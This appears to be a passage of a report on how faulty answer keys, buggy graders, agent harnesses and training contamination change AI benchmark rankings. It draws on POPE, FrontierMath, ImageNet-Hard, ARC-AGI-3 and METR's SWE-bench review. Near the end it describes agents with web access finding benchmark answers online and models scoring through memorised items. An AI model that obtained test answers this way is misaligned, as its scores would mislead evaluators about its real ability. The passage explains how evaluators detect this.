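The evidence about the hidden test set is indirect. Among the 30 systems with the best hidden-test scores, about 83% of pairs have the same order on the development and hidden test sets (a Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, of 0.664). The noise calculation predicts only about 70% (0.41). Zhou and colleagues consider the higher agreement consistent with similar faults in both sets, which would raise the same systems' scores on both. They acknowledge that their calculation may instead overestimate how much the faults change the development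 ranking. That explanation is at least as plausible, because the calculation makes very pessimistic assumptions about individual items.

The hidden test set still doesn't show which order is right, because two sets with the same kinds of mistake would also produce similar rankings. Outsiders can't rule this out, since they can't inspect the secret answer keys.

### Faults in grading and test software

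DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made one of the largest jumps. Truong and colleagues report that it ranked third from last among 90 models on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second afterwards. A model built for long reasoning is unlikely to be among the worst at school arithmetic.

Grading faults probably account for much of the jump, since they far outnumbered wrong answer keys in the 100 questions that people checked. The grader rejected correct answers because of their format. It also took the last number in a response as the answer, so a model could solve a problem, finish by repeating a figure from the question and get no credit.

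DeepSeek-R1's low original rank is therefore poor evidence that it was bad at arithmetic. Its revised rank of second is also weak evidence that it was better than the models just below it, because strong models answer nearly every GSM8K question correctly and a difference of a few answers can move a model many places. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) reports only the two ranks, not the scores needed to judge the gaps between models.

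Software faults can also reverse comparisons between models that control robots. *Faster and Better?* (2026) tests methods for speeding up these models. On a task called Rotate QRCode, the original model scored 3 points lower than ProbeFlow, one of the faster versions, but 6 points higher after the researchers fixed the benchmark's bugs. A few trials could account for that change. Chance can't plausibly explain the result on a second benchmark, where the original model's success rate rose from 0.4% to 53.2% after bug fixes, moving it from last place to first.

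### Relabelling yes-or-no questions about images

POPE tests whether models that accept images report objects that aren't there. Its questions, such as "Is there a motorcycle in the image?", are about 500 photographs. In each of its three variants, the answer key is "yes" for 1,500 questions and "no" for another 1,500. The variants share the "yes" questions but differ in how the makers chose the absent objects for the "no" questions.

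For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all the images and agree on each answer. Of the original "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. The errors included a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and some parsley labelled as broccoli, while a teddy bear labelled as a bear counted as ambiguous. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models on both the original and the corrected versions.

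By average F1, POPE's main score, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth. The larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from 12th to second, and PaliGemma2-3B from 14th to fourth. The two InternVL models' mistakes, averaged over the variants, show what happened:

| | InternVL2.5-26B | InternVL2.5-78B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers on the original questions | 54.0% | 43.7% |
| Original labels: objects missed | 98 | 254 |
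| Original labels: absent objects reported | 217 | 64 |
| **Original labels: all mistakes** | **315** | **318** |
| New labels: objects missed | 12 | 78 |
| New labels: absent objects reported | 215 | 60 |
| **New labels: all mistakes** | **227** | **138** |
| F1, original and new labels | 90.1%, 91.3% | 88.7%, 94.1% |

The 26B model answers "yes" more readily than the 78B model. This raises its score when the answer key wrongly lists an object as present, because "yes" is then marked correct and "no" is marked wrong. In the variant that picks absent objects at random, about 140 "yes" keys were wrong. The 78B model answered "yes" to at most 33 of those questions, and the 26B model to at least 51. After relabelling, most of the 78B model's apparent misses no longer counted as errors, because the object was absent or its presence was debatable.

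This reversal has the best evidence of them all. The labellers reviewed every image, so their choice of which answer keys to check did not depend on any model's failures. The 78B model now makes 88 fewer mistakes on about 2,730 questions. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that wide, even if the two models never failed the same question, which would maximize the number of questions that only one of them got right. Several questions share each image, which weakens the evidence somewhat, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

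Neuhaus and Hein warn that the revised set has fewer "yes" than "no" questions, which could favour cautious models. The 78B model still leads, 94.7% to 92.6%, when both kinds of question have equal weight. Dropping the ambiguous questions probably also helped the 78B model, since cautious models tend to answer "no" to them. First place is undecided because the new top three models are within 0.1 points of one another.

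### What moved the order

Where the order changed, the original lead was generally small compared with the number of faults in the benchmark. The InternVL models were three mistakes apart on 3,000 questions, and relabelling changed or removed 23% of the "yes" answers in the key. Contextual-SQL's lead over CHESS was larger, at 11 points, but nearly half the items needed correction. ResNet-50 kept its lead over ResNet-18 because too few images had known wrong labels to reverse the order.

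A high fault rate alone wouldn't normally change which system ranks higher, because errors that affect both at the same rate shrink the expected gap without reversing it. In the BIRD and POPE comparisons, the faults penalised something that one system did more often than the other, such as counting each card once or answering "no" when asked about a doubtful object. Grader errors can also affect systems unevenly. On Omni-MATH, Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro changed places when a different model judged the same answers.

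## Comparisons whose order held or whose gap grew

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems, had faults in more than two-fifths of its problems, but correcting them left the models in much the same order. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The final count was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes that the group released on June 12:

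| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

The 135 corrected and 12 removed problems make up 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that model rankings are similar on version 2, with higher scores for all models.

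### One FrontierMath pair, before and after

GPT-5 Pro dates from October 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro from early 2026. On version 1 of Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in the table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, or 18 of the 48 problems that count. GPT-5 Pro had solved six, and apparently seven after Epoch AI repaired a faulty grader in January. On version 2, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 58.54% according to The Aggregate Digest (2026), and GPT-5 Pro scored 19.5% according to Epoch AI's data file.

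| Tier 4 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 24 of 41 (58.5%) |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 of 48 (14.6%) | 8 of 41 (19.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's lead | 11 problems (22.9 points) | 16 problems (39.0 points) |

GPT-5.4 Pro stayed ahead, and its lead grew by 16 percentage points. About four of those points come from the smaller number of problems, because a lead of 11 problems equals 26.8 points on a set of 41. The other 12 come from GPT-5.4 Pro extending its lead by five problems.

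The lead was hard to attribute to chance even on version 1. In the least favourable case for the leader, where the two models solved no problems in common, McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.04 on version 1 and *p* = 0.007 on version 2.

Some of the growth may have causes other than the repairs. GPT-5 Pro's version 2 score is from a new run that started on June 12, so its answers could differ by chance even on problems that Epoch did not change. Its version 1 score may also predate the tenfold increase in the text limit.

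### Why the order could survive

Most of the change is what one would expect if a faulty problem were simply impossible for every model. Let *φ* be the share of faulty problems, and suppose a model would solve them as often as the sound ones if they were repaired. Then

version 1 score ≈ (1 − *φ*) × version 2 score

This is the earlier equation for a faulty grader, with a wrong-fail rate of *φ* and no wrong passes. In Tiers 1–3, 128 of 300 problems (42.7%) were faulty, and in Tier 4, 19 of 50 (38%) were.

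| | Version 2 | Predicted version 1 | Actual version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 82.5% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 58.5% | 36.3% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 19.5% | 12.1% | 14.6% |

The predictions are all slightly low, perhaps because a reasonable answer still earned credit on some faulty problems. The predicted Tier 4 gap was 24.2 points, and the actual gap was 22.9. Here the faults acted like a lower maximum score, which narrowed the gap without favouring the weaker model.

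A lower maximum score matters more as models improve. If 38% of Tier 4 was impossible, no model could have scored much above 62% on version 1. By September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had solved all 41 problems on version 2.

"Similar" rankings are weak evidence about the order of close pairs. In OpenAI's April table, GPT-5.5 Pro led GPT-5.4 Pro on Tier 4 by a single problem, 19 to 18, and those two could swap places while the rankings stayed similar overall. The newsletter doesn't quantify the similarity. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch also filled in version 2 scores only for a selection of notable models, and notable models from different generations tend to be far apart in score.

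### Large flows, small net change

FrontierMath scores rose steeply. Corrections can also change a great many marks and leave a score almost where it was.

ImageNet-Hard is an image recognition benchmark made up only of images that the model CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. This selection was meant to find difficult images, but it also collects mislabeled ones, because a model consistently fails on those too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* measured the effect on ImageNet's validation set, where 11% of all labels are wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% were mislabeled. About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from that validation set, and 32% of those images have no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts.

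The study rescored 103 models on this half in two ways. Lenient scoring accepts the original label and any class that human relabellers found in the image, so it can only raise a model's score. It raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring accepts only the classes that the relabellers found, and it uses only the 4,767 images that contain an ImageNet class. On these images, the same model's score went from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be zero (95% interval: −0.2 to 2.2 points).

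The model gained marks on 26% of its former errors and lost them on 13% of its former successes. The second rate is only half the first, but it applies to nearly twice as many images:

net change = (gain rate × share of errors) − (loss rate × share of successes)

| | Share of images | Rate | Change in score | Images, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former errors now right | 35.7% | 26% | +9.3 points | +440 |
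| Former successes now wrong | 64.3% | 13% | −8.4 points | −400 |
| **Net** | | | **+0.9 points** | **+40** |

The published change is 1.0 point; the difference is due to rounding. About 840 marks, or 18% of the total, changed, but the score moved by only one point. The model lost 400 marks it had wrongly been given because the original label named something absent from the image and the model named it too. Checking only the answers originally marked wrong would have missed these losses and shown a gain of nine points.

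The gap between two models changes by the difference between their net changes, so it can stay the same even when hundreds of each model's marks change. But a small difference in losses can shift the gap. If a competing model with the same original score had lost 11% of its successes instead of 13%, it would have finished 1.3 points ahead.

### What a high rank correlation covers

*Hard or Mislabeled?* summarises the effect on the order of the models with Kendall's tau:

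τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau between the original ranking and the one under strict scoring was 0.93. This means that of the 5,253 pairs among the 103 models, about 96.5% kept their order and about 180 reversed. Models in the top ten moved by up to two places.

A second figure, 0.90, comes from a sample of 598 images from all of ImageNet-Hard, which also includes sketches and photographs from other collections. Two AI judges corrected the labels in this sample. Among the images that humans had also relabelled, the judges marked 17% as mislabelled, when the true share was 32%. Images whose wrong labels they missed are scored the same way in both rankings, which makes the rankings look more alike than they should, so the 0.93 is better evidence.

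Both figures also depend heavily on easy pairs. The 103 models differ widely in accuracy, and no plausible set of corrections would put a poor classifier above a very good one. Changes in rank within the top ten are more useful than tau for judging whether one top model really beats another.

A conclusion can change even when tau is high. A model's *effective robustness* is how far its accuracy on a hard test lies above or below what its accuracy on ordinary images would predict. For 22 models trained on images paired with text, average effective robustness on ImageNet-Hard was −3.7 points with the original answers and +2.1 with the corrected ones. On the half with human corrections, it rose from −12.5 to −8.4. So the claim that these models do worse than expected holds on that half but not on the full set, which relies partly on the AI judges.

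### How little a small audit can rule out

*KnowVis* tests whether image generators get facts right, for example whether a drawing of a convex lens shows parallel rays converging. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, checks each image against a checklist and passes it only if it meets every required point. On 480 images that people had also marked, the judge's verdict matched theirs 88% of the time.

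To see whether the judge's errors affected the ranking, the researchers had people correct its verdicts on 50 images from five generators. The leader stayed first, and the second and third models swapped. Five models form ten pairs, so one swap gives a Kendall's tau of (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.80.

Fifty images are too few to give much reassurance. If the researchers divided them evenly, each model had ten, and re-marking one image moves a score by ten points. A model that truly passes half the time would have a standard error of 16 points on ten images. Even if the judge had made no errors on the leader's ten, its true error rate on that model could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The audit would probably have revealed a large bias toward one generator, but it could easily miss a bias of five or ten points.

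In their other check, the researchers used 240 prompts and ten generators. They replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash and then with GPT 5.5, and each time about four of the 45 pairs of generators changed order. The top two generators kept their places, and no generator moved by more than two places. About four pairs also changed order when the researchers reran the original judge with the same settings, so some of the reordering after a change of judge may be ordinary variation between runs.

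### Gaps hidden near the ceiling

People tend to stop using a benchmark once leading models all score around 95% on it, because they assume the remaining errors are the benchmark's fault. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on fifteen older benchmarks, with models available in January 2025. They gave each question to several models and read every question that at least one of them got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They call the revised versions *platinum benchmarks*.

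This way of choosing questions suits comparisons. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that it misses a faulty question if every model's answer matches the key, but by the same-answer rule, such questions cannot change the gap between any two of the models used to flag questions.

The faults accounted for very different shares of the errors:

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Average errors before | Average errors after |
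|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 300, 273 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300, 274 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270, 268 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several texts) | 250, 184 | 26.4 | 2.3 |

On the high school mathematics questions, OpenAI's o1, at its "high" setting, led the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by at least 18 questions before the cleaning and by exactly 20 after. On the 268 cleaned questions, o1 made 1 error and Claude made 21. The cleaning removed two questions and changed no answer keys, so on the original 270, o1 must have made between 1 and 3 errors and Claude between 21 and 23.

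On the cleaned HotpotQA questions, 23 of the 24 model versions tested made between zero and four errors. The original set included 72 faulty questions that the team later removed or relabelled, and these added about 24 errors to the average model's total. If each model had failed a random third of the 72, the difference between two models would have had a standard deviation of nearly six questions, more than the largest difference among the 23 on the cleaned questions. Models often fail the same faulty questions, so the true figure is probably smaller, but the original scores were still weak evidence of which model was more reliable.

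Cleaning a benchmark can make the gap between two models look larger without changing the difference in their error counts. On the cleaned SVAMP questions, o1 at its "high" setting made no errors and Gemini 1.5 Flash made 13. Faulty questions had added 14 or 15 errors to the average model's count. If they added that many to both of these models, the original counts were roughly 14 and 27. The difference would still have been 13, but Gemini would have appeared to make only about twice as many errors as o1, even though o1 made no real errors.

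For the lead itself to grow, the faults must have cost the stronger model more. GSM8K-Platinum, a revision of GSM8K in the same style, separated models that had looked equal near the ceiling. An invented case shows how that can happen. Two models each make 50 errors on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 60 of which are faulty:

| | Errors on 60 faulty questions | Errors on 940 sound questions | Total |
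|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **B** | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Removing the faulty questions turns the tie into 5 errors for A and 20 for B. This difference has a *p* of 0.004 even if the two models never failed the same sound question. The models had tied only because B matched the faulty answer keys on 15 more questions than A did.

A weaker model can match the answer key on a flawed question without any special knowledge of the key. One GSM8K question that Vendrow and colleagues removed starts with ten stalls of cows, then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". A model that misses the contradiction may make the same calculation as the question's writer, while a model that detects it has to guess what the writer meant.

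### Checking whether a lead will survive

These cases suggest some checks that a reader can make on a reported lead, often before anyone has read the whole disagreement set.

The lead should be larger than the net corrections that could plausibly go against it. A pilot sample of disagreements gives an estimate of how many corrections to expect. If each one is equally likely to help either model, the net change has a standard deviation of

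√(one-item corrections + 4 × two-item corrections)

A lead of more than twice this amount is fairly safe. In the 500-item example, 10 corrections changed the gap by one item and 11 changed it by two, which gives √54 ≈ 7.3, so a safe lead would have been about 15 items. A led by ten, and the gap actually changed by 18, which is more than 15 because the faults in the example favoured A.

On FrontierMath, this calculation separates secure leads from insecure ones. OpenAI's April scores for version 1 convert to these numbers of solved problems:

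| | Tiers 1–3, of 290 | Tier 4, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 152 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 150 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 145 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 138 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 127 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 107 | 8 |

Epoch later corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3. Suppose that for any two of these models, a fifth of the corrected problems, or about 25, are solved by one model but not the other. The standard deviation of the difference in their scores is then five problems. GPT-5.5 Pro's lead of 25 over Claude Opus 4.7 is well over twice that, but its lead of seven over GPT-5.4 Pro is less than twice that. If GPT-5.5 Pro solved 8 of those 25 problems and the other model solved the remaining 17, GPT-5.5 Pro would lose its lead over GPT-5.4 Pro but keep its lead over Claude Opus 4.7.

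The calculation assumes that the faults affect both models equally. Checking this requires comparing the models' wrong-fail rates and wrong-pass rates separately, because a small net change can hide many changed marks. The one-point rise on ImageNet-Hard, for example, hid some 840. For the FrontierMath pair, the version 1 score was 64% of the version 2 score for GPT-5.4 Pro and 75% for GPT-5 Pro. That difference comes down to one problem, since GPT-5 Pro's figure would also be 64% if it had solved six problems on version 1 instead of seven. With numbers this small, a reviewer learns more from examining which answers the faults give credit for. In the text-to-SQL comparison, several faulty keys gave credit for double counting, so there was reason to expect uneven effects before anyone computed a rate.

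A reliable lead should also appear in different parts of the benchmark. The six models in the table form 15 pairs, and 14 of those pairs have the same order in Tiers 1–3 as in Tier 4. In the remaining pair, GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 Pro by five problems in Tiers 1–3 but trails it by one in Tier 4, so these results don't show which model is better at math.

The most informative subset is the items reviewers found sound. In the 500-item example, A led by ten items overall but by only one on the sound items, so nearly all of its lead came from faulty items. Other subsets, such as subjects or levels of difficulty, should be chosen before anyone looks at the results, and small ones will disagree by chance. If A's expected lead were two items in each of five 100-item subsets, each subset would still have about a one-in-three chance of showing B level or ahead.

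Finally, the order should hold under every reasonable treatment of ambiguous items. Vendrow and colleagues removed badly written questions, including 86 of 250 from SQuAD2.0, a reading test. Another team could have kept many of these and accepted several answers to each, which would probably favor a model that is good at guessing what a writer meant. On ImageNet-Hard, the same model improved by eight points under lenient scoring and by one point under strict scoring, though part of that difference arises because the two scores cover different images. If the leader changes depending on whether a checker keeps, drops or leniently marks the ambiguous items, the benchmark doesn't show which model is better.

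## What a checked gap still does not show

If reviewers have judged both models' answers to every item, and the corrected lead is too large to be chance, they have shown that one system did better on these items. The system includes the prompt, the settings and the software that feeds the model information and carries out its actions, so the lead may come from any of these. It may also come from one model having been trained on the items. Even if one model really is better at passing the items, it may not do more useful work.

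### The setup around the model

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, shows how much the setup matters, because its scoring leaves little to dispute. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and it scores better if it needs fewer actions. The game determines whether a level is complete, so there is no answer key that could contain errors.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, uses to test models. The standard setup is the same for every developer's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other setup, called a provider adapter, uses features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

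*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard scores of two leading models from November 2026. The scores in the other column come from ARC Prize's results page. That page doesn't list the setup behind Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the score is so far above the standard one that it presumably comes from an adapter.

| | Standard setup | Developer's own setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
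| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| **Leader** | Fable by 10.9 points | GPT by 2.3 points |

GPT-6.2 Astra's score drops 29.7 points when it moves to the standard setup, while Claude Fable 5.2's drops only 16.5. That 13.2-point difference is enough to reverse their order, even though every output may have been graded correctly. Uneven grading errors can also reverse an order, but regrading the outputs would not undo this reversal.

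Settings within one setup also affect the score. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed it. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. More effort didn't always help in the standard setup, where the model scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% at the "low" level. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

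OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which setup is fair. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued that the model does much better when it can keep that reasoning and condense old material. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, these two settings put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out developers' special settings to keep comparisons fair. The main question was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection that lacked features Claude's already had. If so, the nominally identical setup held GPT-5.6 Sol back more than Claude.

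ARC Prize now reports results from both setups because the standard one compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's tools. The adapter result is more relevant to a customer who will use those tools.

Comparing one model's adapter score with another's standard score is indefensible. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in the same column, which looks like a rise of 92 points. With the standard setup for both, the rise is 55 points. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software.

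### Agent software and hosting

Coding benchmarks have the same problem. The software that runs a coding agent determines which tools the model gets and how it receives their results. Epoch AI reports that changing this software on SWE-bench Verified makes "up to an 11% difference" for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The article doesn't say whether these figures are percentage points or proportions of the score, though people often repeat them as percentage points. If they are proportions and GPT-5 scores about 65%, the difference for GPT-5 is up to about seven points. Even that is far larger than the 0.8 points that once separated the two leading agents on the benchmark.

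Simpler tests are less sensitive to the choice of prompt and temperature. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions, chance could explain that spread.

The company that hosts a model can affect its score more than the prompt does. Many companies run the same open models, and Epoch AI found that some returned empty or cut-off responses, or allowed less text than they advertised. In its test of hosts, it counted errors that persisted after three retries as failures. In one case, a service that forwards requests to hosts did not pass the reasoning setting on to Amazon's hosting service, so gpt-oss performed equally well at the low, medium and high settings. The model developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference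 on τ-bench between its own connection and the standard one.

Anyone who reads the outputs can see some of these faults. A checker can count empty, cut-off and missing responses separately for each model, and rerun those items for both models before comparing abilities. The checker also needs to confirm how many items each model was tested on. Because of technical problems, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified items. The missing 23 are 4.6% of the benchmark, so a comparison with a model tested on all 500 should use only the 477 shared items.

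Epoch AI recommends using the same agent software for both models to compare them, and using leading commercial products to find out how much a model can do. Testing both models both ways takes twice as many runs, but shows whether their ranking depends on the software.

### Items a model has seen before

A model that saw an item and its solution in training can pass it without being able to solve similar ones. Reading the answer usually won't reveal this, because a remembered answer looks the same as one the model worked out. A model can sometimes recite an item, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, but this doesn't show how many points the model gained from memorization.

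New items give a better estimate. The checker runs both models on items of the same kind, written after both finished training, and compares the two gaps:

A's gain from exposure ≈ A's lead on old items − A's lead on new items

"A's gain" here means how much more A benefited than B, so it is zero if both benefited equally. New items that are about equally harder for both models don't distort it much, but new items that happen to suit one model do.

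Small sets make this estimate very uncertain. In the invented 500-item benchmark, B leads by 1.6 points after correction. Suppose A leads by 2.0 points on 500 new items. B then appears to have gained 1.6 + 2.0 = 3.6 points from exposure. If each gap has a standard error of 1.7 points, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.7² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.4 points

The 95% interval runs from −1.1 to 8.3 points, so the data are compatible with no exposure. A comparison between two sets of this size can reliably detect only a gain well above five points.

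A checker can test for memorization with fewer new questions by changing a number or condition in an old item so that the right answer changes, then seeing whether the model still gives the old answer. A model may also give the old answer because it missed the change, so the checker should give both models the same altered items.

The wrong answer keys that reviewers will already have collected can also provide evidence that a model has seen the answers. A model is unlikely to independently reach a key that contains an arbitrary slip, such as the impossible −√2 in the star problem, so a model that often matches such keys has probably seen them. Matching a natural mistake is much weaker evidence, because a model can double-count cards in a database without having seen the faulty query.

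Keeping items secret lowers the risk without removing it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the foundation's earlier puzzles, says that the foundation reports leading scores only on private or semi-private tasks. The puzzles are grids of coloured squares, given to language models as numbers. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's analysis, mentions models that used the right colours although nobody had told them which number stood for which colour. This suggests that they had trained on public puzzles of the same type, though not necessarily on the hidden ones. Practice on the format could still favour one model over another.

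Agents can also find the answers during the test. Epoch AI warns that an agent with web access may come across the original dataset or a site that has copied part of it, and that evaluators have to keep updating the list of blocked sites. Unlike exposure in training, this leaves a record, so a checker can search both models' logs for the pages they opened and read the items on which either model found a solution online.

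### Patches that pass but would not be merged

The items in SWE-bench Verified come from real projects, but a score of 60% does not necessarily mean that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often the projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, would accept the agents' repairs.

METR recruited four maintainers of Python projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, from five models on 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from mid-2024 to September 2025, so the results may not apply to current models.

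The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted each one or requested changes. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they may have recognised some. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed tests and asked them to ignore missing tests.

Code review is partly a matter of taste, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. METR used this as the standard for the models:

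adjusted score = share of issues with a patch the maintainers would merge / 0.68

A model with mergeable patches for 34% of the issues therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. The 31 failing patches they reviewed support this assumption, since the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 issues.

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 points higher than the share of issues with a mergeable patch, and 24.2 points higher than the adjusted share. These differences imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and produced a mergeable patch for about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after allowing for how strictly they judge human work.

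The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. The 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%. Using those limits in place of 68% would put the average difference between about 16 and 30 points, which is substantial even at the low end. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

Better tests would remove only some of the difference. In some cases the maintainers found that a patch didn't fix the issue or broke other code. A careful check of the items could have caught these wrong passes. In other cases the code worked but was badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. The benchmark only tests whether the code works, so these passes are correct, and checking them wouldn't reveal the problem.

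METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also prevent many of the complaints about style.

### Did the differences between the models hold?

The maintainers' decisions can change the models' order, but dividing every model's merge rate by 0.68 can't. METR doesn't list the merge rates as numbers, but it converts the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

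| | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first by both the tests and the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5 was second by the tests but level with the oldest model by the maintainers' decisions. METR considers the time horizons behind these rankings unstable, because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length and the calculation has to extrapolate beyond them. However, the maintainers' reasons also support GPT-5's lower ranking, since METR found it substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

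In two other comparisons, the tests overstated one improvement and missed much of another. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely rose, because many of the newly passing patches had poor code. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed by three issues on the tests, but METR found that Sonnet 4.5 had improved mainly in code quality.

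None of this establishes a new ranking of the models. METR reports no paired test between any two models, and with 95 issues and merge rates around 23%, the standard error of a gap between two models is probably about four points, so only a gap of more than eight or nine points would be clearly more than chance. The evidence that models improve more slowly by maintainers' decisions than by the tests is also weak. Adjusted scores based on those decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. Without GPT-5, which wasn't the best model on release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

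### Which work, and at what cost

A model that is better at one kind of work may be worse at another. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A software company that chose by the overall index would pick the model that does worse on the benchmarks closest to its work.

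Equal accuracy doesn't make two models equally good choices either. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested models three times on each of 21 tasks with Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, but Fable 5.1 did better on every other measure, including price. Its 63 runs cost $75, or about $1.30 per success.

A model can also lead a comparison without being good enough for the work it would be used for. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index.

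### What each claim needs

People often move from a benchmark score to a recommendation in one sentence. The claims in between need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A scored higher than B on this version of the benchmark | Both scores, from the same items, grader and setup |
| A answered more of these items correctly | Verdicts on the disagreement set, or a random sample of it, with both models re-marked |
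| A would also lead on similar items in this setup | A significance test that allows for clusters and repeated runs, and a lead on items that neither model has seen |
| A is better at this kind of task | The same order in a standard setup, in each developer's own setup and on other benchmarks of the same skill |
| A's output is more often good enough to use | Blind review of both models' output by people who would have to use it |
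| A is the better model for this work | A trial on tasks from that work, in the software its users have, counting cost, time and the effort of correcting mistakes |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores support the first claim for Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard setup and for GPT-6.2 Astra in the developers' own setups. They can't support the fourth for either model, because the models' order changes with the setup. METR's study provides the right kind of evidence for the fifth claim, but covers too few issues to separate models with similar scores.

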